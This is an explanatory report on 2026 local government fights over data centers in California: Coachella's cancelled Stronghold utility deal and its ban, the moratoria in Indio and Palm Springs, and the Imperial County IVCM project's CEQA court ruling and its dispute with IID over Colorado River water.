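Coachella's city council voted unanimously on February 11, 2026, to approve the utility agreement with Stronghold. Residents then learned how heavily the planned utility depended on data centers, and hundreds came to meetings to object. On June 4, the council voted unanimously to end the agreement.

### The first calls for a moratorium

In April, Stephanie Ambriz, a community organizer from Coachella, asked the council for a moratorium on data centers. Other residents wanted a public discussion of the project, and several council members said they would push for one, KVCR News reported. Hundreds of people turned out to oppose the campus that month, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

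On April 30 the local group More Than Politics CV started an online petition for an immediate ban. In *Petition for a Ban on Data Centers in Coachella*, Zamora and Gonzalez (2026) wrote that the city had already committed at least $500,000 and would probably have to spend more. That matches the city's estimate of its costs under the agreement.

The city held a town hall in early May. Beatrice Eslamboly, whose consulting firm the city had hired to run it, told the audience that the city had not approved any data center. The Palm Springs Post reported that many residents doubted this meant much, since the council had already signed the agreement.

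The town hall also alarmed Stronghold, whose lawyers wrote to the city on May 12 about the "content and tone" of the discussion and asked for written assurance that the city would honor the agreement. The company was spending heavily on the utility at the time, including on its connection to the Imperial Irrigation District's grid. Gonzalez and Guiboa told the council that the city had acknowledged the letter but did not mention any assurance.

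### The five-hour meeting of May 27

Hundreds of people came to the council's next meeting on the project, which lasted more than five hours. Everyone who spoke except the developer opposed the project, according to KESQ's *Coachella to meet Thursday on data center moratorium following protests* (2026). Some of the crowd came from Palm Springs, Palm Desert and Cathedral City, so the turnout did not reflect opinion in Coachella alone.

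Alex Rodriguez, Stronghold's government affairs advisor, told KESQ that some data centers elsewhere had been nuisances but that California's strict environmental rules made this one different. He also said the campus would generate power for future homes and include a fire station. Elizabeth Humphreys, who lives in Indio, replied that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed AB 93, a bill that would have required data centers to report their water use. The veto left a gap in the state's rules on water, but the campus still needed a full environmental report under CEQA.

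When Stronghold's representatives spoke, the meeting grew so tense that sheriff's deputies came in as backup. The deputies later escorted the representatives out through a back exit and made no arrests, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella City Council Floats Moratorium on Data Centers as Community Opposition Grows* (2026).

Ambriz threatened to recall council members. *Coachella Faces a Revolt Over Its Data Center Deal* (Marra, 2026) reported that all four members supported a moratorium by the end of the night. V. Manuel Perez, a Riverside County supervisor, had also withdrawn his support for the project, whose second stage would have been on county land.

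The council told staff to draft the moratorium and decided to hire outside lawyers to review the Stronghold agreement. In *Third-Party Legal Review of Municipal Utility Development Agreement with Stronghold Power Systems*, Guiboa (2026) estimated that the review would cost $10,000 to $25,000. An outside review made sense because the city's law firm, Best Best & Krieger, had helped prepare the search that led to Stronghold. The council also asked to discuss whether to seek competing bids for the city attorney's work, according to a City of Coachella staff report (2026).

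### June 4: the moratorium and the end of the agreement

The council called a special meeting for June 4 and heard three hours of public comment. Raul Ruiz, the area's congressman, wrote in a letter that he "unequivocally" opposed the data center and that it would raise costs, PS Tribune reported.

The moratorium needed four votes, and all four members on the council at the time voted for it.

The City of Coachella's *Urgency Ordinance No. 1229* gives the council's reasons for finding a current and immediate threat. The main one is that a developer could apply for a data center and gain a right to build it before the city had written suitable rules. Coachella had a better case for this than a city with no applicant, because Stronghold had already applied once. But the site still needed rezoning, which the council could refuse, so Stronghold was unlikely to gain that right soon. Some other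 findings describe uncertainty more than danger, such as the finding that nobody knew whether the city's electrical system could serve several large data centers. A court might have found the ordinance too weak, but there is no public sign that anyone challenged it.

The council then turned to the agreement. Bogard and Guiboa gave it four options:

- End the agreement.
- Suspend it while staff studied data centers.
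- Negotiate changes with Stronghold, possibly including a utility with no data centers.
- Take no action for the time being.

As the two officials pointed out, negotiating might have let the city keep its utility plan. It would also have prolonged the city's relationship with Stronghold, which residents wanted gone and which had designed its whole proposal around data centers. The council ended the agreement, unanimously according to NBC Palm Springs (2026), and told staff to draft a permanent ban.

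Before the vote, Councilwoman Denise Delgado told residents that they had every right to be angry and that the council was trying "to make it right," according to KVCR News' *Coachella council approves data center moratorium, directs staff to draft ban*. Many residents still wanted to know why the council had approved the agreement.

Mayor Frank Figueroa also responded to Toper Taylor, the mayor of Indian Wells, who had urged Coachella in an op-ed to accept the campus. Figueroa said Taylor had "no business telling the city of Coachella and its residents what is good," according to NBC Palm Springs. He called it appalling to say that "you people in Coachella are poor," his paraphrase of Taylor's remarks about the city's weak tax base. Figueroa had a fair point about who should decide, but he did not address Taylor's argument that Coachella needed the money.

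### Who would bear the burden

Many opponents saw the project as environmental injustice. Coachella is a largely working-class city where 97% of residents identify as Latino. Tabitha Davies, a farmer and nonprofit director from nearby Sky Valley, told the council in April that someone had chosen to put the campus in Coachella and "not in a wealthier part of the valley." Juan De Lara, a University of Southern California professor whose family lives in Coachella, said in August that some people treated the eastern valley as "a dumping ground" for things they did not want on the west side, The Riverside Record reported.

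Neither speaker showed that Stronghold chose Coachella because its residents are poor or Latino, and there are simpler explanations. A Stronghold affiliate owned land there, and the city had sought a company to build its utility. Developers also generally favor rural areas. KVCR News cited a Pew Research Center analysis that found more than two-thirds of planned data centers in rural areas, although most existing ones are in cities.

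But the argument about burdens does not depend on the company's motives. Large sites are cheaper in poorer places, so projects that need them tend to end up near poorer people. The people in the mobile home parks across from the site would have lived with any noise and exhaust, while most of the computing would have served customers elsewhere. Maria Duarte, who has lived in the valley since the 1970s, said in Spanish that the company was there to make money and that residents would suffer in the long run.

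Stronghold's chief executive, Scott Bailey, responded in August by writing to the council that the first phase could have brought in $54 million a year, including money for schools and the local water district (KVCR News, *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers as opposition swells*, 2026). The developers had earlier promised the city about $21 million a year, but the new figure also counts money for other public agencies. If the extra $33 million came from the basic 1% property tax, the buildings and servers would have to be worth $3.3 billion. That is believable for a 270 MW campus, but the company would have had to find tenants to fill it.

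Air quality was also part of the argument. The slides that staff showed on June 4, the City of Coachella's *Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), describe the valley as already violating federal standards for ozone and particles. This is right about ozone but only partly right about particles. The US Environmental Protection Agency classifies the valley as violating its standard for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, much of which is windblown dust. The agency did not list the valley as violating the pre-2024 limits for PM2.5, the finer particles found in diesel exhaust.

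Diesel generators would still have made the ozone problem slightly worse, because they emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone in sunlight. But most of the valley's ozone blows in from the Los Angeles area, so the exhaust would have affected the nearest neighbors more than the valley as a whole. According to the slides, health effects have been documented up to 0.6 miles from a data center. That distance would include the mobile home parks but not the elementary school two miles away.

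Nobody knew how much diesel exhaust the project would produce. According to Marra, the plans called for three microgrids (small local power systems) with fuel cells and batteries. Fuel cells emit far less nitrogen oxide than diesel engines, but many data centers also have diesel generators, and the city had no environmental study showing what Stronghold would install.

### The risk of a lawsuit and the fate of the utility

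City officials warned on June 4 that ending the agreement would very likely lead to litigation at taxpayers' expense. Bogard and Guiboa did not estimate the cost because they considered it too speculative. Figueroa said that residents had promised to stand by the council, and asked, "What price would I put on my mom's life?"

Stronghold seemed likely to sue, and it could argue that the city had no right to leave the agreement so early without cause. But under the draft agreement, the company had little chance of recovering its early costs and could not claim indirect losses. The city's legal fees might have been a larger expense than any damages.

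After the vote, Stronghold said it was disappointed and was considering its options. Bailey's letter in August was another protest. No lawsuit or claim for damages has come to light since, but there could still be a dispute, because the draft sent disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. A company generally has a year to present a contract claim to a California city, so Stronghold may have until June 2027.

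The utility plan collapsed with the agreement. The utility still formally exists, but it has no builder, financing or large customer. The city could go back to the other two companies that applied in 2025, TerraVerde Energy and City Light and Power Engineering, since its reviewers had judged both qualified. Either one would still have to find customers to pay for the system. As Marra pointed out, the east side is still short of power lines.

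### The permanent ban

On July 8 the council unanimously extended the moratorium by 10 months and 15 days. George Cortez, a resident, said he had to find someone to cover for him at work to attend, and that people were tired of coming to repeat themselves. Cherie Cabral, the construction industry representative who later opposed South El Monte's moratorium, asked the council to judge each project on its merits, according to KVCR News' *Coachella extends data center moratorium as city moves toward possible ban* (2026).

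A week later the planning commission unanimously recommended a ban. It asked staff to spell out the exemptions and to consider putting the ban before voters.

The council gave the ban its first approval on August 12, again unanimously. Nearly two dozen people spoke, all in favor. "We're fixing what we created," Figueroa said. Kendra Reif, the community development director, said that data centers use a lot of land, water and power but provide few permanent jobs, and that the city wanted to keep its industrial land for better employers. The argument about land and jobs is the strongest of these for a permanent ban, because it would apply even to a quiet data center that used little water.

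Ordinance No. 1231 defines a data center as any building or site whose main purpose is to store, manage, process and transmit digital data. The banned uses include server farms, AI training, cloud computing and email services, according to The Riverside Record's report on the text that went to the council. The ordinance sets no minimum size, and its list of banned uses includes "small data storage facilities." KVCR News misleadingly described it as a ban on large AI data centers with exceptions for some small ones.

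The exemptions depend on what the equipment is for. A business may have a server room if it is "incidental, subordinate and specifically related" to the main permitted use of the property. Government agencies, schools and telecommunications facilities that the city code already permits may keep their computer systems. Hospitals, public safety agencies and utilities may also process data for their own operations, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella Council Set to Take Up Permanent Data Center Ban* (2026). A small building that rents servers to other companies would be illegal.

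Staff advised against a ballot measure, arguing that an ordinance would take effect sooner and that the council could update it as technology changed. The argument about timing is weak, because Coachella's council could pass a ban before an election, as Monterey Park's did. The argument about updates is better, since only another election can correct a mistake in a voter-approved ban. Figueroa still asked staff to look into the cost and timing of a vote, because a future council could repeal the ordinance.

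The council gave the ordinance final approval on August 26, and it was due to take effect 30 days later. Coachella was the first city in Riverside County to ban data centers permanently, according to *Coachella, Palm Springs Take Action On Data Centers* (Ramirez, 2026). Residents cheered in the chamber. Figueroa credited the community groups Viva La Causa, Leadership Counsel and Coachella Unincorporated. Ash Vega of Viva La Causa said the campaign had taken months of going door to door in a mostly Spanish-speaking immigrant city. Carla Rocha, a resident, told the meeting that the lesson was also for residents, who had to keep track of what the city was doing.

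### The pauses in Indio and Palm Springs

Indio, Coachella's larger neighbor, acted a day before Coachella did. Its council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium on June 3, although the city had no data center applications, according to City of Indio's *Indio City Council Approves 45-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). State law requires a four-fifths vote, not the two-thirds stated in the city's announcement, but either threshold means four votes on a five-member council.

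On July 15 the council extended the moratorium by 90 days and asked for a permanent ban. Councilmember Oscar Ortiz acknowledged that data centers could bring construction jobs and tax revenue but thought the risks to water and air were greater. He said the council could reconsider if the technology improved. Brian Halvorson, the community development director, confirmed that nobody had applied to build one. "But obviously this is a community concern, and that's why we have a moratorium," he said, according to The Riverside Record. A developer's lawyer could use that remark to challenge the moratorium, because the law requires an immediate threat, and public concern is not enough.

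Staff had hoped to have the ban in effect by early November, but the schedule slipped. On October 7 the council extended the moratorium a final time, to October 16, 2027, according to KESQ's *Indio City Council extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). *Indio Extends Data Center Moratorium For Up To 1 Year* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that the city is using the time to draft the ban.

Palm Springs adopted its own 45-day moratorium on the night of Coachella's final vote. Councilmember Grace Garner, who proposed it, wanted time to study the needs of hospitals and other places that already have a lot of computing equipment. The city already seems to have a small data center of 4,376 square feet, run by the internet provider Cognet, according to The Palm Springs Post's *Palm Springs joins other valley cities in temporary ban on data centers*. Planning director Christopher Hadwin expects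 to finish new zoning rules in the first half of 2027.

The moratorium was due to expire on October 10 unless the council extended it. Data centers might still be blocked after that, because Palm Springs prohibits any use that its zoning code does not specifically permit, and the code does not mention data centers. Staff therefore believe they are "arguably" illegal there already. This also makes the moratorium harder to justify, because a use that is already illegal poses little immediate threat.

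## The Imperial County data center and the ruling on environmental review

The councils in Monterey Park and Coachella could refuse the data centers proposed there. In Imperial County, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing (IVCM) tried to design a project that officials could not refuse. It expected to build without an environmental study because county zoning had allowed data centers since 2017. The county agreed that the project did not need a study, but a judge disagreed.

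### The site and the plan

IVCM wants to build a one-story, 950,000-square-foot building at Aten and Clark Roads, on about 75 acres of unincorporated land. The site borders the cities of Imperial and El Centro, with farmland to the south and a Border Patrol station to the east, according to the notice of exemption that Imperial County (2026) filed in April. Two neighborhoods in the city of Imperial adjoin the site. The nearest homes are within about 200 feet, according to the Sierra Club's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, which began the environmental group's lawsuit.

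The data center would draw up to 330 MW through its own substation, more than six times the maximum at Saturn Street in Monterey Park. Tesla batteries on the site would store 862 megawatt-hours, enough to run the data center at full load for about 2.6 hours. For longer outages, IVCM first planned 132 natural gas generators but later said it had cut the number to 20.

KPBS's *The plan to build a massive data center in Imperial County* (2026) put the cost at $10 billion and reported that, by some estimates, the facility could be among the largest data centers in the world. Those estimates are generous, since the biggest new data centers need about three times as much power. A separate dispute with the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), the local public utility, concerns the facility's water and electricity supply.

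IVCM describes the building as "designed exclusively" for artificial intelligence, according to Piedmont Exedra's *This million-square-foot data center would be the biggest in the state*. In a July 2025 email quoted by the Sierra Club, Sebastian Rucci, IVCM's chief executive and lawyer, told Jim Minnick, the county's planning director, that Google would use the data center to train its Gemini models. The email does not show that Google had agreed to anything.

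### The argument that IVCM could build as of right

"Our whole goal is speed," Rucci told KPBS in December 2025. KPBS (2026) reported that Rucci had aimed for a ministerial project to avoid CEQA's requirements.

The developer first applied to the City of Imperial. The city says its staff replied in April 2025 that the zoning code did not list data centers and that the project might need environmental study. The developer withdrew the application in August. The county's rules looked more favorable because in 2017 the county had added data centers to the permitted uses in its light and medium industrial zones. About 70 acres of the site are zoned industrial. The other five are zoned for agriculture, and the developer planned only a retention basin there.

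IVCM and the county reasoned in three steps:

1. Data centers are a permitted use in these zones, so IVCM does not need a conditional use permit, which would let officials decide whether the use suits the site.
2. The remaining permits, such as those for grading and building, depend on fixed standards. Officials must grant them if IVCM meets the standards.
3. CEQA does not cover ministerial permits, so the data center needs no environmental study.

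The site consists of five parcels and a county road, Leimgruber Road, which IVCM wanted to merge into one lot. County planners said the merger was the only step over which the county had discretion, but they proposed to exempt it from environmental review as a minor alteration. In court, IVCM argued that even the merger was ministerial.

The second step is the weakest. Zoning can settle what an owner may build, but how much judgment officials use when they review later permits depends on the rules for each permit, as the California Supreme Court found in the case about Stanislaus County's water wells.

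The City of Imperial and the Sierra Club also objected to reviewing the permits one at a time, which they called piecemealing. In its original court petition, the city said it did not oppose responsible data centers that went through an open public process, but objected to this "serial ministerial approval process." The county's own filing with the state supported the objection. It described the merger as preparation for a data center complex, which made it hard for the county to argue that the two were unrelated.

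### From the planning commission to the supervisors

The county took its first formal step on November 3, 2025, when it approved IVCM's grading application with conditions and treated the approval as exempt from CEQA. AI Coachella Valley's *Imperial Valley Data Center Fight Sets Governance Precedent for Neighboring Valleys* (2026) describes the approval as a grading permit, but the parties later agreed in court that the county had never issued a permit and that IVCM could not move earth until it met all the conditions.

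The City of Imperial sued in early December to overturn the county's approvals and block construction, KPBS reported in *Imperial Valley city sues to force environmental review of massive data center* (2025).

The planning commission considered the lot merger on December 18. Five commissioners voted for it and two against, but the motion failed because the ten-member commission needs six votes to pass a motion, according to the packet that Imperial County (2026) prepared for the supervisors. Only seven members attended. The commission then voted 7–0 to postpone the matter until IVCM had held workshops with the two neighboring cities and the community. Imperial County noted in a press release that nobody had moved to deny the merger.

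IVCM appealed to the Board of Supervisors the same day. On December 26 the City of Imperial (2025) objected that the supervisors could not skip the planning commission, which had not finished with the application. The city also filed its own appeal to make sure the supervisors would consider its objections if they went ahead anyway.

IVCM later complained in court that the commission had wanted the two cities and the community to agree that the project was "valuable in that location." The county's rules for lot mergers contain no such test, and a developer could never be sure of passing it. IVCM was right to object, but the demand suggests that the commission's members thought they had a real choice.

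The supervisors heard four hours of testimony on April 7, 2026. Some speakers feared for their health and the environment, while others saw the project as a badly needed boost in an area with some of the state's highest unemployment, according to E&E News' *Huge data center project advances in Southern California*. The board approved the merger 4–1, with Martha Cardenas-Singh voting against it, according to inewsource's *Imperial County approves data center moratorium* (2026).

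Several supervisors correctly emphasized that they were voting only on the merger. But this also illustrated the opponents' complaint, because no public body ever voted on the data center as a whole.

The board also agreed to vacate Leimgruber Road, which means giving up the public's right to use it. Neither decision took full effect immediately. The county would record the merger only after the parcels, which had several owners, came under common ownership and IVCM had dealt with the easements across them. On April 8 the county filed a notice of exemption, which gave opponents 35 days to sue under CEQA.

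### The two lawsuits

The Sierra Club sued on May 8, five days before that deadline, and joined the city's case, *City of Imperial v. County of Imperial*, on May 28. In February the court had found the city's amended complaint insufficient, AI Coachella Valley reported, and the city filed another in March. The court also denied the county's request to decide the case on the written pleadings alone, according to KXO Radio.

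The Sierra Club's main claim was that piecemeal approvals could obscure the project's true environmental impact, according to KPBS's *Sierra Club sues Imperial County over approval of massive data center complex* (2026). The group also cited a warning from the county's air pollution control district, which had required a health risk assessment for the generators because their preliminary score exceeded a cancer risk of 10 in a million. Such a score is a screening result and does not measure actual risk, but opponents needed only a fair argument of significant harm, not proof, to get an environmental impact report (EIR).

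The trial on July 29 lasted less than a day. The petitioners argued that the county had declared the grading exempt too early, before the planning commission could complete its report, according to *Imperial County judge hears arguments over a data center lawsuit* (Dodd, 2026).

### Judge Anderholt's reasoning

Judge L. Brooks Anderholt issued a 20-page tentative decision on August 31. A tentative decision does not bind the court, though some news reports treated this one as final. *Judge preparing to halt massive Imperial County data center, order environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) was a more accurate headline. Both sides' later filings quote the decision at length and show how the judge reached it.

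Anderholt ruled for IVCM on the first point, finding that it was too late to challenge the 2017 ordinance that had added data centers to the zoning code. But the judge wrote that "zoning alone does not establish that every later data center development is ministerial." Because the county had described the 2017 changes as minor and its staff had not analyzed data centers separately, the 2017 review could not substitute for a study of this project.

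Anderholt then applied the test from the Stanislaus case, which is whether officials have authority to shape a project in response to environmental concerns. Under the county code, the engineer may deny a grading permit, refer it to the supervisors, or attach conditions that serve the purposes of the grading rules. One standard is whether grading would make irrigable land unfit for farming. The public works department had also asked for a drainage plan, street improvements and a traffic study. Anderholt accepted that checking fixed technical criteria involves no discretion, but found that the county's review went further.

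Anderholt decided the merger's status by considering the data center as a whole, whereas the county had classified each permit separately and concluded that there was nothing to study. "Before classifying individual permits, the agency must identify the CEQA project," the judge wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). Under the state's CEQA Guidelines, an approval with both ministerial and discretionary elements counts as discretionary. Because the merger and the road vacation belonged to the same project as the grading, the judge did not have to decide whether the road vacation would be ministerial on its own.

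Anderholt also rejected the county's backup argument that the merger was a minor alteration, finding that unusual circumstances and the cumulative effects of such projects ruled out the exemption.

Finally, the judge found enough evidence of possible harm to require an environmental impact report. The evidence concerned the load on the electrical grid, water for cooling, air pollution, battery hazards, noise and cumulative growth. For example, the Imperial Irrigation District had told the county that the district's electrical capacity was limited.

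In the ruling reported on September 9, Anderholt overturned the approval. The judge wrote that the county had "prejudicially abused its discretion" by approving the merger before finishing the review required for the whole project. The tentative decision contained the same sentence, so IVCM's objections had not changed the judge's mind on the central issue.

### IVCM's objections and the answer to them

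IVCM filed its objections on September 1 and replaced them with an amended version the next day. The Sierra Club and City of Imperial noted in their September 8 answer that the county did not join the objections.

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's best argument was that a grading permit only covers earthwork. In the company's *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision*, Rucci wrote that no grading rule let the county require the data center to be smaller, be quieter or use less water. The brief relied on a 2017 appellate decision about an erosion-control permit in Sonoma County. The court found that permit ministerial because the applicable rules gave officials no meaningful power to reduce environmental harm. If Imperial County's engineer has no such power either, an environmental impact report on noise and water could not change the engineer's decision.

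The petitioners replied that the CEQA Guidelines presume building permits to be ministerial but deliberately leave grading permits out of that presumption. They cited a 1975 case in which a court found a grading permit discretionary. They also argued that a power to impose conditions that serve the "purposes" of the grading rules is too open-ended to be a fixed standard.

An appeals court could reasonably side with either party. Drainage and traffic are environmental concerns, and if the county has real discretion over them, that might be enough to bring the whole project under CEQA. But most of the harms the neighbors feared would come from operating the data center, and neither side quoted a grading rule that would let the county control those harms.

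The parties also disagreed about contaminated soil, which Anderholt had cited as a further reason to treat the grading as discretionary. IVCM answered that the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control regulates the contamination and that the county has no power over it. The petitioners said IVCM had raised this argument too late, and they disputed its claim that it had decided to avoid the toxic area.

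IVCM had a narrower complaint about the burden of proof. Anderholt wrote that the county "has not shown" that its role was limited to checking fixed standards, although challengers normally have to prove that an agency broke the law. The wording is awkward, but it probably would not get the ruling overturned, because Anderholt also cited specific provisions of the county code, which an appeals court would largely interpret for itself.

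IVCM argued that the judge had set aside the merger without finding that the supervisors had any power to refuse it. Anderholt had pointed to the public hearing, the hours of testimony and the conditions the board imposed. IVCM was right that a hearing does not give officials a power they otherwise lack, but its argument was weakened because the county's own planners had publicly described the merger as discretionary.

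### Should the judge have ordered a full report?

IVCM also objected to the remedy, because it wanted the county to start with an initial study and then decide what kind of review the project needed. This could have saved a lot of time, since an initial study can lead to a mitigated negative declaration, as it had for the Saturn Street project. State law does not let courts tell an agency how to use its discretion, and IVCM argued that the kind of review was up to the county.

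The petitioners' position seems stronger, because once a judge has found a fair argument that a project could cause significant harm, the agency has little choice under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) but to prepare an environmental impact report (EIR). The petitioners had been asking for an EIR since the city's first filing, and they cited cases going back to 1973 in which courts had required one.

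IVCM said the judge had relied on the original plan for 132 generators, although it had presented a plan with 20 to the supervisors on March 26, before they approved the merger. The new plan also had a 191-foot setback and an earth berm. If 132 generators were to supply the full load of 330 MW, each would produce 2.5 MW, and 20 of that size would supply 50 MW, or about 15% of the load. Using fewer generators could greatly reduce the exhaust, but it would make the data center much more dependent on its batteries.

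The petitioners said there was no credible evidence of the reduction, because IVCM relied on an undated slide presentation and an email to the air district. They also said the promise was not binding. That is a good reason to have an EIR, which would let the county study the smaller design and make its limits enforceable. The change also does little to address the findings about water and the grid.

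Anderholt barred the county from processing any permits for the project except as the decision directed. Rucci, arguing for IVCM, said a literal reading would defeat the order's purpose by stopping the county from studying the application at all. The petitioners answered that the exception plainly allowed environmental review. Their reading makes more sense, because the same decision ordered that review.

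### What the ruling leaves open

Under the ruling, the county may still approve the data center after completing an environmental impact report, even if the report predicts serious harm.

IVCM read the tentative decision as confirming that it does not also need a conditional use permit, while the petitioners thought the judge had left that and other zoning issues open. A permit requirement could matter more than the EIR, because it would give the county clear authority to refuse the project or restrict how it operates. CEQA does not give agencies new powers, so without a permit requirement the county might finish a long study and still have a weak legal basis for limiting noise or water use.

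The petitioners' best zoning argument rests on the outdoor substation and batteries in the plans, because the county code permits a data center in the light industrial zone "within enclosed building." IVCM says that the batteries and generators are accessory uses, which the code allows alongside the main use, and that the code permits utility substations. The petitioners reply that IID would not own this substation. Transferring it to IID would have required the county to create a separate lot for it, but the merger created only one.

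They also argue that the county could not have meant to include huge AI data centers when it used the term in 2017. This is less convincing because the county set no size limit, and a zoning term usually still applies to later, larger buildings. According to Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief*, the county still described data centers as permitted by right when it adopted its moratorium in June 2026.

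No appeal of the September ruling has come to light, nor has any sign that the county has begun an EIR. IVCM may still have time to appeal. In California the deadline is generally 60 days after a party or the court clerk serves notice of the judgment. If nobody serves notice, the deadline is generally 180 days after the judgment, which would give IVCM until at least March 2027. An EIR would begin with a public notice inviting comments on what the county should study.

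State law generally gives an agency a year to finish an EIR for a private project, though large projects often take longer. If the county had started one in November 2025 instead of declaring the grading exempt, it might have been close to finishing by the time IVCM lost in court. Residents continued to oppose the project after the ruling and were still campaigning over it in local elections at the end of October, according to *'I don't trust them'* (Meyers, 2026).

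## Water and electricity for the Imperial County data center

Even with an environmental review, IVCM would need water and electricity for its data center. The usual supplier of both is the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a public agency with an elected board. IID provides electricity to more than 160,000 customers in the Imperial and Coachella Valleys. It also holds rights to 3.1 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year, about 70% of California's share. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.) The Imperial Valley uses more of the river than any other area in the seven states that rely on it, according to Water News Network's *Data Center Developer Sues for Right To Use Colorado River Water*.

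The Colorado River is the Imperial Valley's only source of fresh water, and in 2026 it fell to dangerously low levels, according to KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* (2026). Power outages are frequent, especially in summer, and local officials often ask people to use less water. "We've always been told to conserve," Francisco Leal, an engineer who lives next to the site, told KPBS.

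### The wastewater plan

IVCM first planned to cool the data center with treated wastewater. In December 2025 Rucci told KPBS that he had an agreement to buy 6 million gallons a day from the cities of Imperial and El Centro. The data center would use 750,000 gallons a day, and the rest would go to the Salton Sea, a large, shrinking lake in the north of the county. In February a post on the website of Rucci's law firm said that the project "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River."

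That was misleading, because the cities' wastewater starts out as river water. The valley's treated wastewater also generally drains to the Salton Sea, so the project would have reduced the flow to the lake. Still, reusing wastewater would have avoided a new demand for fresh water from the river.

The deal was also in trouble before Rucci described it to reporters. In its later lawsuit, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing (IVCM) says that the City of Imperial backed out on November 26, 2025, after eight months of work, and that El Centro followed in December. The company says it had agreed to upgrade both treatment plants and pay the cities millions of dollars. Both cities say they discussed the idea but never agreed to it. IVCM tried for four more months to revive the plan, then turned to the Imperial Irrigation District.

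### How much water is 750,000 gallons a day?

Over a year, 750,000 gallons a day comes to about 274 million gallons, or 840 acre-feet. IVCM asked IID for slightly more, 880 acre-feet, or about 287 million gallons. News reports often give 260 million gallons, which is too low for either figure. The company probably based its request on a neighboring 160-acre farm, since its application assumes the farm uses 5.5 acre-feet per acre, or exactly 880 acre-feet in total.

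| Compared with | Yearly amount (acre-feet) | The data center's 840 acre-feet as a share |
|---|---|---|
| IID's river entitlement | 3,100,000 | 0.03% |
| Water IID transfers out of the valley | about 600,000 | 0.14% |
| IID's remaining reserve for new non-farm projects | 18,620 | 4.5% |
| The 160-acre farm's ten-year average | 803.7 | 105% |

KPBS reported that 260 million gallons would meet the household needs of 7,300 county residents for a year. At that rate, 274 million gallons would supply about 7,700 people, or 4% of the county's population.

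Farms use 97% of the water IID supplies, so the reserve for new non-farm projects is a better measure of what IID can offer than the share of the river entitlement, which IVCM emphasizes. The reserve was originally 25,000 acre-feet, and IID estimates that such projects could request up to 50,000 over the next 10 to 20 years.

A data center's demand for water is also less flexible than a farm's. In a severe drought, a farmer can leave a field dry for a season and be paid for the lost crop, but a data center needs water every day and usually needs the most in hot weather.

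As TechRadar pointed out, the lawsuit matters far more for the precedent it could set on whether industry can take over farm water than for the volume in dispute. The county wants to attract industry to its planned "Lithium Valley," and Water News Network's *Lawsuit Tests Water Strategy Behind California’s Lithium Valley* describes the case as a test of whether farm water can supply such projects. A hundred data centers of this size would use 84,000 acre-feet a year, less than 3% of IID's entitlement but more than four times its remaining reserve.

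IVCM can fairly argue that its use of the water would be worth more to the county than farming. It promises 100 permanent jobs and $28.7 million a year in taxes, according to *Imperial County approved a massive data center. Then it changed its mind* (Brennan, 2026). That is about $34,000 in taxes per acre-foot, which no ordinary farm could match. But the company made the forecast itself, and farm water also supports farmworkers, equipment dealers and truckers.

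### Why IID refused

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing (IVCM) applied for the water on April 22, 2026, and offered to permanently stop irrigating the 160-acre farm. IID refused on May 1 in a letter that IVCM attached to its lawsuit, citing Regulation 21, a rule on service to small parcels. The rule bars new canal connections within 300 feet of a drinking water supply with enough capacity, and the City of Imperial has a large water main within that distance of the site.

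IID said the rule helps it meet its commitments under the federal Safe Drinking Water Act to reduce the use of untreated canal water in homes and similar places. It did not say that water was scarce. It suggested that the city could supply the data center and ask IID for more water if necessary. This was unworkable for IVCM because the city had already abandoned the wastewater talks and was suing to stop the project.

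### The lawsuit over river water

IVCM sued IID on June 5, making eight claims. The strongest is that Regulation 21 does not apply. IID's rules have a separate category for industrial service, and its policy on non-farm projects lists both data centers and cooling water as industrial uses. Drinking water safety also has little to do with cooling servers. IID could answer that Regulation 21 has its own procedure for "non-domestic" uses, so the rule covers more than homes.

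The company also identified three fields inside the city, zoned at least partly for industry, that receive canal water even though city mains run within about 60 feet of them. But IID lists one of the fields as a farm, IVCM's own exhibit describes another as farmed, and the rule restricts only new connections, which weakens the comparison.

If IVCM wins on Regulation 21, the court might only tell IID to reconsider. IID's policy is to consider, before approving a water agreement, whether the responsible agency has adequately studied the project's environmental effects. Suzuki reports that a September ruling overturned the county's approval. That ruling therefore gives IID a better reason to wait than the one in its May letter. IVCM argues that IID cannot defend that letter with new reasons, but IID might still be able to use them in a new decision.

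The claim about the farm is harder to judge. California's Water Code treats water saved by fallowing as conserved water, which the holder of the right may transfer to another use. IVCM says IID relies on the same law to send about 600,000 acre-feet a year to San Diego and other areas outside the valley, where industry uses some of it. IVCM asks why a business in the valley cannot do the same. IID could reply that it controls those transfers because it holds the water rights. In addition, much of the conserved water comes from more efficient irrigation, which keeps land in production. IID's policy lets applicants supply their own water through conservation, but IID must approve the method.

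IVCM also overstates the offset when it claims "no net new demand." The farm has used an average of 803.7 acre-feet a year over the past decade, and IID allotted it only 733.6 in 2025. Those figures are 76 to 146 acre-feet short of the 880 requested. IVCM would make up the difference mainly from a 46-acre industrial parcel with no history of water use, so much of that water would be new demand. A permanent offset would also need a commitment that outlasts the company's lease on the farm.

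Fallowing could also affect the Salton Sea, even if it saved as much water as the data center used. Some of the water on an irrigated field runs off into drains that feed the lake, while evaporative cooling sends most of its water into the air. IID warns in its policy that moving water from farms to industry could affect the drains and the lake. An environmental impact report could estimate the size of this effect.

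Several of IVCM's claims concern unequal treatment. Farmers can get service by filing a form and can share water among their fields, but a new industrial customer needs a contract and the board's approval. IVCM relies on *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation District*, a 2020 decision in which a state appeals court said IID must treat all categories of users equitably. The court also found that farmers have a right to service but not to a fixed amount of water, and it left IID broad discretion. IID may therefore be able to justify different rules for industry, especially since factories and data centers cannot easily cut back in a drought.

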